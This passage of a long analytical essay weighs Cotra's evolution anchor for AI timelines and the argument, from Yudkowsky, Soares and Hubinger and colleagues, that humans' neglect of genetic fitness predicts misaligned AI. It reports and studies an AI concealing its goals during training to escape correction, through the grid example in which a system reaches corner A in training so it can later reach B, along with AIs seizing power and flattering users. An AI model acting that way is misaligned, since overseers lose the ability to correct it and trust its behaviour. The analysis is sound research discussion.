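The close match with the low end of Shulman and Bostrom's range gives Cotra's estimate only limited support, because both figures assume that simulating a neuron takes very little computation. *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, so Cotra's assumption comes to about 33 FLOP/s for each. The electrically realistic models that Shulman and Bostrom considered need 1.2 million FLOP/s per neuron, which would raise the anchor to about 4 × 10^45 FLOP.

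Cotra spent less time on this anchor than on any of the others, and she knew of reasons both to lower and to raise it. It could be lower because engineers could select for intelligence directly and use smaller populations, since the number of animals in nature depends on how many a habitat can feed, not on how many an efficient search needs. It could be higher because she left out whatever came before true neurons, and because simulating the DNA of the simplest animals might take more computation than simulating their nerves. She let these considerations roughly cancel out and kept 10^41 as the middle of a range with a spread of about five orders of magnitude.

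### How the most expensive anchor can support early AI

The evolution anchor is the largest of Cotra's six estimates, so giving it more weight makes the forecast later, as Janvi Ahuja and Victoria Schmidt note in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*. It supports the case for early AI only as an upper bound. If a blind search found human intelligence with 10^41 FLOP, then a search guided by engineers should need no more than that, and possibly far less.

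Cotra gave only a 10% chance that training would take about as much computing as evolution did, but a 90% chance that it would take that much or less. Part of her evidence for the 90% figure was that animals were under strong pressure to recognise objects and control their movements, and AI systems had made substantial progress on both with a tiny fraction of the computing. By her count, AlphaStar's entire training run used about as much computing as a hundredth of a second of evolution. If training were no more efficient than natural selection, AlphaStar should have been about as capable as the first jellyfish-like animals with neurons.

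Doubts about the evolution anchor can therefore make a forecast earlier or later. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, considered evolutionary search so inefficient that he cut the anchor's weight from 10% to 3%. Moving the other 7% to anchors that require less compute makes the forecast earlier. But someone who doubts that 10^41 FLOP would be enough, perhaps because of the selection effects that Shulman and Bostrom discussed, should move weight to the bottom row of the table. That row covers the case in which Cotra's model assumes that transformative AI will not arrive this century. She thought one could defend giving it 25% instead of 10%.

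Neither change moves the middle of the forecast much. If the anchors are ordered from least to most compute and the overlap between their ranges is ignored, 35% of the weight lies below the medium-horizon anchor and 65% lies at or below it, so the halfway point is about in the middle of that anchor's range. Moving the evolution anchor's 10% to the bottom row doesn't change the halfway point, because the evolution anchor and the bottom row are both above it. Spreading the 10% over the anchors that require less compute lowers the halfway point but keeps it within the medium-horizon range. The evolution anchor has more effect on how sure one can be that transformative AI will arrive this century.

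### The cost of simulating a world

An upper bound on the computation evolution used has to include everything its search needed. The forecaster Nuño Sempere argued in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* (2022) that Cotra's estimate, like Shulman and Bostrom's, leaves out the computation needed to simulate the animals' surroundings, which affect what their neurons do.

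Sempere didn't know how much this would add. He estimated that the game Minecraft needs about 5 × 10^11 FLOP/s, but simulating a whole planet with a realistic atmosphere might be far too much for current supercomputers. Ahuja and Schmidt calculated that running the hardware for Minecraft for a billion years would take 5 × 10^27 FLOP, and that running the hardware used for one simulation of the Earth's atmosphere for as long would take 4 × 10^29. Both are negligible next to 10^41, but one Minecraft world would probably be too small to hold 10^21 worms.

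One reply to Sempere is that a detailed simulated world could fit within Cotra's margin of error. Her estimate allows 10^25 FLOP for each second of evolution. If engineers used another 4 × 10^24 for simulating the environment, the total would rise by less than half. That would provide almost 10^12 FLOP/s for every 100 square metres of the Earth's surface, and a modern gaming computer can simulate detailed scenery and physics with not much more.

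The reply is weaker if each animal needs its own detailed surroundings, because the same budget comes to only 4,000 FLOP/s per worm. Raising that to 10^11 FLOP/s, about a fifth of what Minecraft needs, would increase the anchor by seven orders of magnitude, to 10^48 FLOP.

Cotra had considered how much computing it would take to provide environments, and thought that running the AI would probably take more. Text and images take almost no computing to supply, and programs that play video games use about as much computing as the games themselves. This is a good answer for AI systems that learn mostly from text, but it is less convincing for the evolution anchor, which covers the possibility that engineers must repeat a long search among many competing creatures. Sempere thought his objection should change most people's overall timelines by only roughly 0.1% to 10%.

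The upper bound is much higher if one counts more of nature as computation. A blogger called Meandering Moose assumed one operation per second for every atom in 10^10 people, then multiplied by a million to cover other organisms and the environment. Over the history of animals, that comes to 10^60 FLOP. Most of those atoms surely didn't affect how intelligence evolved, so the figure far overestimates the computation engineers would need. But it shows that Cotra's total depends on the decision to count only nervous systems.

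### An estimate from the Earth's energy

The researcher Ege Erdil tried to avoid that decision by estimating how much computation the Earth's energy could have supported. He took the planet's energy budget to be about 4 × 10^24 joules a year. Landauer's limit is the minimum energy physically needed to erase one bit of information, and at that limit the budget would allow about 10^47 erasures a year. Living things are far less efficient, and most of the energy never reaches them, so Erdil lowered the figure by 11 orders of magnitude. That left 10^36 FLOP a year, or 10^45 over a billion years.

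Ahuja and Schmidt replaced Landauer's limit with the efficiency of the human body. They reasoned that a person gets more computation out of a joule of food than the planet gets out of an average joule of sunlight, so applying the body's efficiency to all the Earth's energy should give an upper bound. They proposed a bound of 1.79 × 10^40 FLOP, a little under a fifth of Cotra's figure, though their results list the bound as 1.67 × 10^40. Their best guess was about a thousand times lower, at 1.79 × 10^37 FLOP.

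The bound is hard to reproduce from that description. A human body uses about 100 watts, so a brain that performs 10^15 FLOP/s performs about 10^13 FLOP for each joule the body uses. At that rate, a billion years of Erdil's energy budget, or 4 × 10^33 joules, would yield 4 × 10^46 FLOP. This is about two million times the bound that Ahuja and Schmidt proposed, so their model presumably includes large further reductions.

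They also warn that this conversion of energy into FLOP might be fundamentally flawed, and that it probably leaves out the energy needed to simulate an environment, since simulating a process can take more energy than the process itself. Even taken at face value, the new bound lowers the anchor by less than one order of magnitude, a small change compared with the disagreements about what to count.

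### The 20-watt objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky thought that no refinement would make such a number useful. In his 2021 essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*, he argued that evolution and engineers use computation so differently that the amount evolution needed can't be used to predict how much engineers will need. He compared computation with energy. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, but it would be silly to predict that AI will arrive once people can supply a computer with 20 watts, which they could already do decades ago.

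Yudkowsky also expected the decisive progress to come from new methods, which an estimate based on 2020 algorithms can't account for, and he thought these would bring AI sooner than Cotra expected. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022) reports that her model gave transformative AI a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Yudkowsky had offered even odds on 2030, though not entirely seriously. He had short timelines even though he dismissed the evolution anchor. He also kept using evolution to predict misalignment, which is consistent because that prediction doesn't depend on how much computing evolution used.

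Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, argued in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021) that most of the critique targets assumptions Cotra did not make about how people will develop transformative AI and how closely her computing estimates determine when it will arrive. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he agreed with most of the specific criticisms of the method but valued it for setting rough limits on the date. Cotra had made a similar point. According to a summary by the research group Epoch AI, she thought her model understates the chance of transformative AI by distant dates, because researchers will probably have found other ways to build it by then.

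Carl Shulman answered the point about new methods differently. He argued that researchers tend to find good algorithms soon after they have enough computing power to run them. If so, new methods matter, but the growth of computing power still largely determines when they appear.

The 20-watt example is a problem for ceilings too, because engineers have had 20 watts for decades without being able to build a mind that runs on them, even though the brain shows that 20 watts can be enough for intelligence. Karnofsky's defence works better for computation, because there is a known procedure for turning 10^41 FLOP into intelligence, which is to simulate the animals and let them evolve. That procedure might fail through bad luck or because the simulated world is not rich enough, but nobody has even an unreliable procedure for building a mind that runs on 20 watts. Evolution therefore gives some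 reason to think that a large but finite amount of computing would be enough, but very little reason to expect AI in the particular year when computing reaches that amount.

### How the forecast fared

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors* (Astral Codex Ten, February 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander checked some of Cotra's assumptions against what had happened since. He drew on data from Epoch AI and on John Crox's 2025 review of a similar model by Tom Davidson. The most important quantity is effective computing, which is the computing in the largest training runs multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. Cotra and Davidson had expected it to grow by a factor of about 3.6 a year, but it grew by a factor of about 10.7.

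On a logarithmic scale, about three-quarters of the shortfall came from underestimating progress in algorithms. Cotra had expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, but they became about 200% more efficient, or three times as efficient. The computing itself grew by a factor of 3.6 a year. The forecasters had expected that much growth from hardware and algorithms combined, which implies that they expected a factor of about 2.8 from hardware.

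Cotra based the figure for algorithms mainly on a single study of image-recognition programs by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They found that by 2019 a program needed 44 times less computing to match the best result of 2012, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI, with a halving every two to three years, because researchers can't optimise directly for a goal that nobody has reached.

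Alexander explains that later research found much faster progress on hard tasks than on easy ones, and the image test was an easy one. Even without Cotra's adjustment, a halving every 16 months is an improvement of only 68% a year. Cotra had said that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model, and a critic who writes as Nostalgebraist had complained at the time that she focused on the wrong parts.

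A simple calculation shows how much the growth rate matters. GPT-3, the most advanced AI of 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP to train. If effective computing multiplies by *g* every year from there, the time it takes to reach a requirement *R* is

*t* = log(*R* / 10^23) / log *g*.

The evolution anchor is 18 orders of magnitude above 10^23. Reaching it would take about 32 years at the expected rate of 0.556 orders of magnitude per year, or about 17.5 years at the observed rate of 1.029.

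| Anchor | Years from 2020 if effective computing grows 3.6 times a year | Years from 2020 if it grows 10.7 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 9 | 5 |
| Neural network, short horizon | 14 | 8 |
| Genome | 19 | 10 |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 21 | 11 |
| Neural network, long horizon | 27 | 15 |
| Evolution | 32 | 17 to 18 |

The faster rate brings the evolution anchor forward from about 2052 to 2037 or 2038. Cotra's model also gave a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2052, but the match is a coincidence. That date depends mostly on the medium-horizon anchor, and it is later than the table suggests because she expected growth to slow down.

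Growth would probably slow before effective computing reached 10^41. Cotra assumed that no one would spend more than 1% of the largest economy's annual output on a training run. For the evolution anchor, she also limited the total gain from better algorithms to a factor of 100,000. If algorithms tripled in efficiency every year for 17 and a half years, the gain would be a factor of more than 200 million. The table is therefore most useful for the anchors that require less computing, since growth has less time to slow before reaching them. When Crox put Epoch AI's figures into Davidson's model, he got a prediction of human-level AI in 2030, close to the table's date for the medium-horizon anchor at the observed rate.

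This record is weak evidence about whether evolution's computation is a good guide, because the forecast hardly depended on it. Alexander points out that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, so the prediction barely changes if one keeps only the anchor for a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days.

Alexander finds that Yudkowsky was right to expect AI sooner than the 2050s, but that the new paradigm he expected had not appeared. The largest recent change in method came in 2024, when developers began letting AI systems use more computing on each answer. Alexander doesn't think that change was big enough to count as a new paradigm.

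### Current training runs and the anchor

Since 2020, developers have produced far more capable AI with far less computation than the evolution anchor. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), writes that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took under 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. That threshold is 15 orders of magnitude below the anchor, and by Cotra's count the world's worms perform 10^26 operations in ten seconds. One commenter on *backslashN's Shortform*, a page on the forum LessWrong, noted that Anthropic's largest models could still have used more, since Kaplan wrote only "most". But even ten times as much would be a tiny fraction of the anchor.

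The comparison slightly exaggerates the gap, because Cotra stated her anchors in terms of 2020 algorithms. If algorithms became three times as efficient every year, 10^26 operations in 2026 would be equivalent to about 7 × 10^28 in 2020, which is still 12 orders of magnitude below her evolution anchor. The adjusted figure is higher than her central estimate for the lifetime anchor. Even without the adjustment, 10^26 is a hundred times her estimate of the operations a human brain performs while growing up.

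By early 2026, according to Alexander, AI systems could already do many tasks that take people hours. If training needed as much computing as natural selection to produce a given ability, ten seconds' worth could not have done this. The gap is a strong reason to move weight from the evolution anchor to anchors that require less computing, which makes the forecast earlier. The evolution anchor remains an upper bound, but one 12 orders of magnitude above current practice has little influence on what to expect in the next few years. Ahuja and Schmidt had already noted in their review that forecasters have less need for a starting guess from biology now that they can extrapolate from AI progress.

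## The argument that humans' neglect of genetic fitness predicts misaligned AI

The misalignment argument depends on why humans ended up with goals other than spreading their genes, and on whether an AI would end up with the wrong goals for the same reasons. It depends little on how lucky evolution was or how much computation it used. Evolutionary psychologists partly explained why humans have these other goals while trying to explain human behaviour.

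### Organisms carry out adaptations

In 1992 John Tooby and Leda Cosmides criticised colleagues who explained whatever people do as an attempt to raise their fitness. Suppose Susan salts her eggs. Natural selection acted on her ancestors and left her with a liking for salt. Tooby and Cosmides thought researchers should ask how that liking works and how it suited people who had to find their salt in the wild, rather than how salting eggs helps Susan leave more descendants. On this view, organisms are "adaptation-executers" rather than "fitness-maximizers". A mind that evolved this way can still have goals, but they will be goals like staying warm or protecting a baby.

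Tooby and Cosmides went further and thought it was probably impossible to build any computational system with the goal of maximizing fitness. If they were right, humans' lack of that goal is little evidence about AIs trained on objectives that a mind can represent, such as winning at chess. The misalignment argument is stronger if selection could have produced people who aimed to maximize their genetic fitness, but other motives were easier to evolve.

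Yudkowsky took up the idea in an early essay, *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers*. Taste buds evolved when sugar and fat were scarce, and they have stayed the same while food has changed. He points out that someone deliberately trying to spread their genes would never eat a cookie unless they were starving.

### How a search can settle on the wrong goal

Hubinger and colleagues extended this observation about organisms into a general account of search processes. They first asked why a search would produce a mind with goals rather than a set of fixed habits.

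In their simple model, a search has a limited amount of effort, *P*, measured by how many times it can halve the set of candidates. It must prepare a creature for *N* situations that each call for different behaviour. It can tune a habit for each situation, or it can build a planner that works out what to do on the spot. A planner that contributes *x* units of effort in every situation costs *f*(*x*) to find, so the total effort that goes into each situation is

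(*P* − *f*(*x*)) / *N* + *x*.

Building something that plans is more useful when the surroundings are more varied. Suppose that *P* is 1,000 and *f*(*x*) is *x*². With 10 situations, the best choice of *x* is 5, and planning supplies 5 of the 102.5 units that each situation gets. With 50 situations, the best choice is 25, and planning supplies 25 of the 32.5 units.

The search compares candidates by their behaviour, so it can select a planner's goal only indirectly, through the behaviour that goal leads to. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with a button that always turns on a lamp ten seconds later and a system that earns a reward when the lamp lights up. A system whose goal is to press the button and one whose goal is to have the lamp on will both press the button as often as they can. They earn the same score, as with the red doors in the maze, even though the delay in the training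 data shows that the reward comes from the lamp.

When several goals fit equally well, the search may keep whichever it reaches first. In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, an online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares use squirrels as an example. A squirrel could in principle bury nuts because it wanted to spread its genes and had worked out that it must survive the winter to mate in spring, but this would require a brain that understood winter, food, mating and how they are linked. Squirrels' ancestors had to survive winters long before they could have had such a brain, and an urge to bury nuts was enough. The urge is a proxy, something that correlated with the training objective and that the animal came to pursue instead.

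A proxy can also take less computation to use. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a child who cares only about spreading its genes. To see why it shouldn't stub its toe, the child would have to work out that an injury slightly lowers its chance of reproducing twenty years later, a calculation that pain makes unnecessary.

A desire for food or an aversion to pain is also much easier for genes to encode than a desire to spread DNA, because the senses already detect food and pain. Early humans couldn't observe DNA, so a desire to spread it would have required genes that somehow built in a theory of genetics. But this can't fully explain why humans don't pursue genetic fitness directly. Early humans knew what grandchildren were, and a single overriding desire for them would have tracked fitness better than the mixture of desires people have, yet selection didn't produce that desire either.

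Hubinger and colleagues expect a system to become good at pursuing proxies first. They leave open what would happen if the search went on for longer, but think the system might then move closer to the real objective, since pursuing that objective requires more parts to be in place. Human evolution may be an example of a search whose environment changed before it could finish. The argument from the human case is weaker if AI developers can keep training past the proxy stage.

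### Sweeteners and contraception

A proxy does not reduce fitness as long as the original link between the two holds. For most of human history, a sweet taste meant sugar, sugar meant energy, and energy helped people survive and have children. A desire for sweetness required only genes that connected a sensor on the tongue to an existing reward system. A direct desire for nutrition would have needed some built-in knowledge of what the body does with food.

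Then chemists made sucralose, which sets off the same sensor but provides almost none of the energy that made sweetness worth wanting. People's enjoyment of diet soda shows that they like sweetness for its own sake, but it doesn't show that this liking now harms their fitness. Where food is plentiful, replacing sugar with sucralose might even improve their fitness. The ice cream and Doritos that Yudkowsky and Soares also mention are better examples of harm, because people eat them past the point where the extra calories do any good.

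Contraception separates a desire from fitness more directly. Natural selection gave people a desire for sex and an attachment to the children that usually followed, and for most of history these were enough to produce more children. Reliable contraception lets people satisfy the desire for sex without having children.

According to the United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024), the world's fertility rate fell from 3.31 births per woman in 1990 to 2.25. Where few children die, a population needs about 2.1 births per woman to maintain its size, and elsewhere it needs slightly more. IntelliNews' *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* (2026) describes a study by Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick, who put the worldwide requirement at about 2.20 and conclude that humanity has probably just dropped below it. The UN doesn't expect this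 to happen for another two decades. Rates vary widely by region, and Pew Research Center gives a rate of 4.0 for Africa.

South Korea is an extreme case. Its fertility rate was 0.80 in 2025, as The Korea Times reported in *Korea's births rise 6.7% to 254,300 in 2025* (2026). At that rate, 100 people, half of them women, would have 40 children, 16 grandchildren and about 6 great-grandchildren. The rate rose to 0.9 in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Births in Korea jump 12.2% in September, fastest nine-month growth on record* (2026). The statistics ministry attributes the rise in births to more marriages, more people in their thirties and more positive attitudes towards having children.

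Birth rates are imperfect evidence of what people want. Some people would like more children but have no partner or can't afford them, and having fewer children sometimes lets parents give each one a better start. How people respond to easy opportunities to spread their genes is better evidence. In *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, another supplement to the book, Yudkowsky and Soares observe that people would rather love a few children than spend all their time in sperm or egg donor clinics.

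In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, Soares imagines an offer to kill you and replace you with something that uses your atoms to spread your genes as effectively as possible. Someone who cared only about genetic fitness should be delighted, but most people would presumably be horrified. They may still place some value on their genes, but their refusal shows that they value other things more, which is enough for the misalignment argument.

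### Yudkowsky's case that it will happen again

Hubinger and colleagues offered evolution mainly as an illustration. Yudkowsky gave it much more weight in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a long list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. He regards humans as the only known general intelligence produced by an outer search. Humans didn't adopt genetic fitness as their goal, even though natural selection had applied that simple, exact criterion for a very long time. He concludes that developers can't give an AI a goal just by training it hard on that goal.

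By Yudkowsky's rough dates, modern humans had been advancing for 40,000 years when farming began, and even farming didn't immediately make their behaviour diverge from genetic fitness. That happened much later, when contraception and many other inventions arrived too quickly for selection to respond. He also expects a similar pattern with AI, in which a system might behave well for a long time, and then several safeguards might fail at once when its abilities jump.

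Another part of Yudkowsky's argument doesn't depend on knowing how humans evolved. False beliefs tend to cause trouble, so training can correct them. A hunter who is wrong about where the deer go will come home hungry. But training doesn't correct a wrong goal that has always led to the right behaviour, because the goal causes no trouble. Yudkowsky thinks this is why the abilities humans evolved on the savannah still worked when they went to the Moon, while the connection between their goals and genetic fitness broke down.

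How much the difference between beliefs and goals matters depends on how many situations developers can train on. Hubinger and colleagues consider searching for situations in which the intended goal and a simpler rival lead to different behaviour. If it takes *k* bits to describe the intended goal, there can be nearly 2^*k* shorter descriptions of rivals, so they expect the search to become exponentially harder as the goal becomes more complex. That may be too pessimistic, because one situation can rule out many rivals. If each new situation ruled out half of the remaining rivals, about *k* situations would be enough. But the rivals that matter most may differ from the intended goal only in situations that developers can't safely create, such as a real opportunity to seize power.

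Kraus (2025) makes a related objection in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, arguing that natural selection had no engineer overseeing it who could pause it, test the creatures in clever ways and make changes. Other critics reject the comparison with evolution for different reasons. Quintin Pope argues that evolution trains minds differently from engineers, and some people cite selective breeding as a case where selection did produce the intended temperament. Kraus's point is compatible with everything Yudkowsky says about unsupervised training. It challenges the inference from one unsupervised search to a development process in which people look at the results and try again.

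### What the analogy shows and what the book adds

Chapter 4 of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, ["You Don't Get What You Train For"], opens with a parable about two aliens, Klurl and Trapaucius, who observe the ancestors of humans a million years ago and try to guess what their descendants will value. To guess correctly, the aliens would have had to foresee both ice cream and the moral arguments that human societies would later find persuasive. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point with the peacock's tail, which makes it harder to escape from predators but attracts mates. They think running evolution again in very similar circumstances would give a wildly different result.

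The evolution analogy is therefore meant to show that the link between training and goals is complicated and hard to predict. This alone does not imply catastrophe, because an AI with unexpected goals might be harmless, or developers might notice the problem and fix it. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that if every complication appeared early and had an easy solution, they would warn only against letting fools build superintelligence. They need further premises to argue that no one should build it.

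One is that some problems stay hidden until it is too late to fix them. Evolution gives this partial support, since nobody could have seen the effect of contraception on human behaviour before contraception existed. But the problems the book describes include an AI concealing its goals, and evolution offers no parallel, because no animal has ever behaved well in order to stop natural selection from changing its descendants' desires. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this kind of concealment with a system that wants to reach corner B of a grid but is rewarded in training for reaching corner A. It will run five times, and training can change its goal only after each of the first two runs. If it goes to B immediately, training will change its goal, and it will reach B just once. If it goes to A twice, it can go to B in the remaining three runs.

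Another premise is that some problems appear only when an AI reflects on its own goals. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a mind uses its current preferences to decide which preferences it would like to have. Humans have learned what natural selection favoured in them, and few have concluded that they ought to want it too. An AI might likewise understand what its developers had wanted without coming to want it. It could also discard any curiosity or kindness they had managed to give it, if it decided that it had no use for those traits. Yudkowsky and Soares write in *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?* that reflection might undo such progress "in an afternoon".

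Human history gives this premise mixed support. It is good evidence that understanding an objective doesn't make a mind adopt it, but weaker evidence that reflection destroys decent values. People have also reasoned their way to caring about strangers, and Yudkowsky and Soares mention changing attitudes to slavery. They reply that these changes depended on the particular values and religious ideas people already had.

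The problem could grow again when AIs build new AIs, since each new system gives goals another chance to change. But someone can fully accept the lesson from evolution and still reject the book's prediction of extinction, which also requires that an AI with the wrong goals can defeat the people who try to stop it. Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* accepts the book's claim that training produces unpredictable goals, but calls the claim about power the weakest part of the argument. It argues that even a superhuman mind would need slow experiments to master systems as complex as living things, and that people could ask other AIs for help.

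### Friendship and the size of the genome

Yudkowsky and Soares don't think gradient descent closely resembles natural selection. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, they argue that the differences make AI more dangerous, because humans got some of their best qualities from a limitation of natural selection that gradient descent doesn't share.

The size of the genome limits how much selection can specify about the brain. The genome holds only about 750 megabytes, much of it repetitive, while the brain has more than 3 × 10^14 connections. Even if the whole genome described only the brain, it would have less than one bit for every 50,000 connections. Selection also adds information slowly, at a few bits per generation. It therefore has to rely on short instructions that have large effects on how a brain grows.

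Seeming to be a good friend was useful to our ancestors. Genes could in theory have encoded detailed instructions for when to be loyal and when they could get away with betrayal, but making people really care about their friends took shorter instructions. Yudkowsky and Soares explain honesty in much the same way. Our ancestors needed to seem honest before they were clever enough to judge when a lie was safe, and genes couldn't hold a complete guide to lying.

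Gradient descent adjusts each parameter directly. Llama 3.1 405B, a language model from 2024, has 405 billion parameters. At two bytes each, they occupy 810 gigabytes, over a thousand times as much as the human genome. A network of that size can store an enormous number of separate conversational patterns, including ones for seeming friendly in one situation and doing something else in another. Yudkowsky and Soares grant that gradient descent is still somewhat biased toward simple solutions, but they think this bias is much weaker than natural selection's.

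Their supplement *Human Values Are Contingent* proposes a similar origin for empathy. Our ancestors needed to predict one another, and each could use their own brain as a good model of another person's. They could guess what someone else felt by imagining themselves in the same position. The imagined feelings affected their own, which is why people wince when a rock lands on someone else's toe. An AI doesn't start with a humanlike body or brain, so it has to learn about people in some other way. Yudkowsky and Soares offer this as a guess and say the real history is probably more complicated.

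### Does a weaker analogy mean more risk?

If they are right, someone who decides that AI training is very different from evolution should become more worried, because the differences remove the shortcuts that made humans kind. This is a fair reply to people who are optimistic about AI because humans turned out reasonably decent. Their optimism also relies on the evolution analogy, so they can't reject the analogy only when it suggests danger.

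By the book's own standards, however, the increase in risk should be small. Yudkowsky and Soares note that most animals don't share human kindness, and that male lions, for example, often kill other males' cubs. They would be saddened but not shocked if only 1% of alien species cared about beings unlike themselves. If that figure were right, even an AI whose training closely resembled evolution would have only about a 1% chance of caring about beings unlike itself, and rejecting the analogy could lower that chance by at most about one percentage point. The inference has a large effect only on someone who already thought that evolution usually produces kindness.

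The genome's limited capacity may also have contributed to the mismatch between human goals and fitness. Hubinger and colleagues argue that it made a desire for fitness especially hard to encode, since genes would have had to supply a model of genetics that people couldn't learn from their senses. An AI can read descriptions of what its developers want, and its weights have far more room than a genome to store them. Hubinger and colleagues also think a small genome favours minds that plan, because a planner is a compact way to produce complicated behaviour. Without the same pressure to be compact, training might produce more habits and fewer long-range goals. Both effects would make AI safer than the human case suggests, but neither is certain, because an AI can understand an objective without wanting it, and developers now deliberately train AIs to plan.

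Yudkowsky has treated the size of the genome differently at different times. In *AGI Ruin*, he predicted that people would "rationalize" their way out of the comparison with evolution by saying that gradient descent has less of an information bottleneck. Three years later, he and Soares used the same difference to argue that AI is unlikely to share human kindness. The two positions are consistent only if the bottleneck had a large effect on whether humans became kind and little effect on whether they came to care about fitness. Hubinger and colleagues' account suggests that the bottleneck affected both.

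AIs' training data also complicates the argument. Collier, in *More Was Possible* (2025), points out that the most capable AIs train on human writing, which contains human values and ways of thinking. When they have misbehaved, their apparent motives have been easy to understand, such as flattering users to keep them engaged. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that predicting friendly people doesn't require being friendly, just as one can learn to predict what drunk people say without getting drunk. That is correct, but an AI that can already imitate a friendly person may need only a small adjustment to behave like one consistently. Imitation could then provide a shortcut to friendliness that doesn't depend on a small genome, though it could equally provide one to flattery, which is also common in human writing.

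Losing confidence in the evolution analogy can raise or lower a person's estimate of the overall risk, depending on their other reasons for expecting a mismatch. Suppose someone thinks there is a 90% chance that an AI's goals will differ from its training objective and a 60% chance that such goals would be disastrous, which makes a 54% chance of disaster. They then lose confidence in the analogy and raise the second figure to 80% because they have less hope of accidental kindness. If the first figure stays at 90%, their estimate of the risk rises to 72%. If it falls to 60%, because humans were their main evidence for a mismatch, the estimate falls to 48%. The estimate rises only if the first figure stays above 67.5%.

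Yudkowsky's first figure would probably not change much. Collier notes that in 2006 he already expected AIs to have alien values, even though he assumed that people would write AIs by hand instead of growing them through training. She means this as a criticism, since it suggests that his view didn't come from facts about modern training, but it also means that he could remain pessimistic without the analogy. Byrnes is a clearer example. In *Foom & Doom 2*, he is pessimistic about alignment but lists the evolution analogy as one of his disagreements with Yudkowsky. But doubting the analogy would usually reassure a reader who knew only that humans use contraception.

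The size of the genome also matters for timelines. Yudkowsky and Soares write that gradient descent can learn more from a thousand batches of text than natural selection stores in genes over a thousand generations. This supports the premise that engineers can find what evolution found, and with much less computing. But they add that natural selection can sometimes discover deeper tricks, because it can change how genes build an organism, while gradient descent fills in the numbers of a fixed design. Someone who doubts the evolution analogy because gradient descent can store so much more therefore has some reason to expect advanced AI sooner, but that difference alone doesn't show whether the AI will be safer or more dangerous.

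## Pope's objection that evolution trains minds differently from engineers

The misalignment argument depends on AI training shaping goals much as natural selection shaped human goals. Some people who find the comparison useful cite a mathematical result that, under certain conditions, mutation followed by selection amounts to a small step of gradient descent. The AI researcher Quintin Pope thinks the comparison fails despite this result, because natural selection changes genes, which only set up the brain's own learning, while gradient descent changes the trained mind directly.

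### Mutation and selection as a gradient step

Treat a genome as a list of numbers, *x*, and let *f*(*x*) be the fitness of an organism with that genome. Each offspring has the genome *x* + *e*, where *e* is a small random change that averages zero and has variance *s*² in every direction. If the changes are small enough, fitness is close to a straight slope:

*f*(*x* + *e*) ≈ *f*(*x*) + *g*₁*e*₁ + *g*₂*e*₂ + …

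Here *g*₁ is the slope of fitness in the first direction, *g*₂ is the slope in the second, and so on. Now multiply everything by *e*₁ and average over many offspring. The first term, *f*(*x*)*e*₁, averages zero because increases and decreases cancel out. So does any term that multiplies two different changes, such as *e*₁ and *e*₂, because the changes are independent. That leaves *g*₁*e*₁², and *e*₁² averages *s*². The same thing happens in every direction, so

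average of *f*(*x* + *e*) · *e* ≈ *s*² × the gradient of *f*.

Suppose a parent's genome consists of two numbers and its fitness is 10. Fitness changes with a slope of 3 in the first number and 1 in the second. The parent has four offspring, one for each way of moving both numbers up or down by 0.1, and their fitnesses are 10.4, 10.2, 9.8 and 9.6. If they reproduce in proportion to fitness, the average genome shifts by 0.003 in the first number and 0.001 in the second. The shifts have the same three-to-one ratio as the slopes, although nobody calculated a slope. Gradient descent also changes each number in proportion to its slope, but it reduces error instead of increasing fitness.

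Four offspring were enough to try every combination of two changes, but a genome with *N* numbers has 2^*N* combinations, and a real population can try only a tiny share of them. Each offspring provides just one fitness score for *N* simultaneous changes, so the effects of the other changes obscure the effect of any single one. With *K* offspring and normally distributed changes, the squared error in the estimated gradient is about (*N* + 1)/*K* times the squared size of the gradient itself. For a model with 405 billion parameters, it would take about 405 billion offspring just to reduce the error to the size of the gradient. Gradient descent gets the slopes for all the parameters from one calculation, which takes only a few times as much computation as running the network once.

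Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, proved a version of the result for neural networks that learn by random changes to their weights. When the changes are small, the network follows gradient descent plus random noise that averages out over many runs. Whitelam (2026), in *Why can genetic algorithms work in high-dimensional search spaces?*, extended this to a simple genetic algorithm. A parent produces several mutated offspring, and the fittest replaces it unless the parent is fitter than all of them. For a network with 241 weights, the average of 480 runs closely followed gradient descent until the slope became too shallow for mutations of that size.

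Whitelam also argues that the noise is less of a handicap than the number of parameters suggests. The slowdown relative to gradient descent is about 2π times the sum of the error's curvatures in all directions, divided by the largest curvature. If the error curves equally in every direction, the slowdown is proportional to *N*. In neural networks, however, the error curves sharply in a few directions and is nearly flat in most. The *k*th largest curvature is roughly proportional to *k*^−*a*, and measurements for many networks put *a* between 0.8 and 1.3. His formula then gives these slowdowns:

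| Value of *a* | Slowdown with a million parameters | Slowdown with a billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (equal curvature) | 6 million | 6 billion |
| 0.8 | about 470 | about 2,000 |
| 1 | about 90 | about 130 |
| 1.3 | about 24 | about 25 |

Whitelam calls this a plausible scaling argument, not a proof, because real networks can have shapes that the formula doesn't allow. But it may explain how researchers have trained networks with up to a billion parameters without calculating gradients. It also fits the timeline argument, since engineers who can calculate gradients get the same kind of step with less work.

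### Whether the equivalence matters

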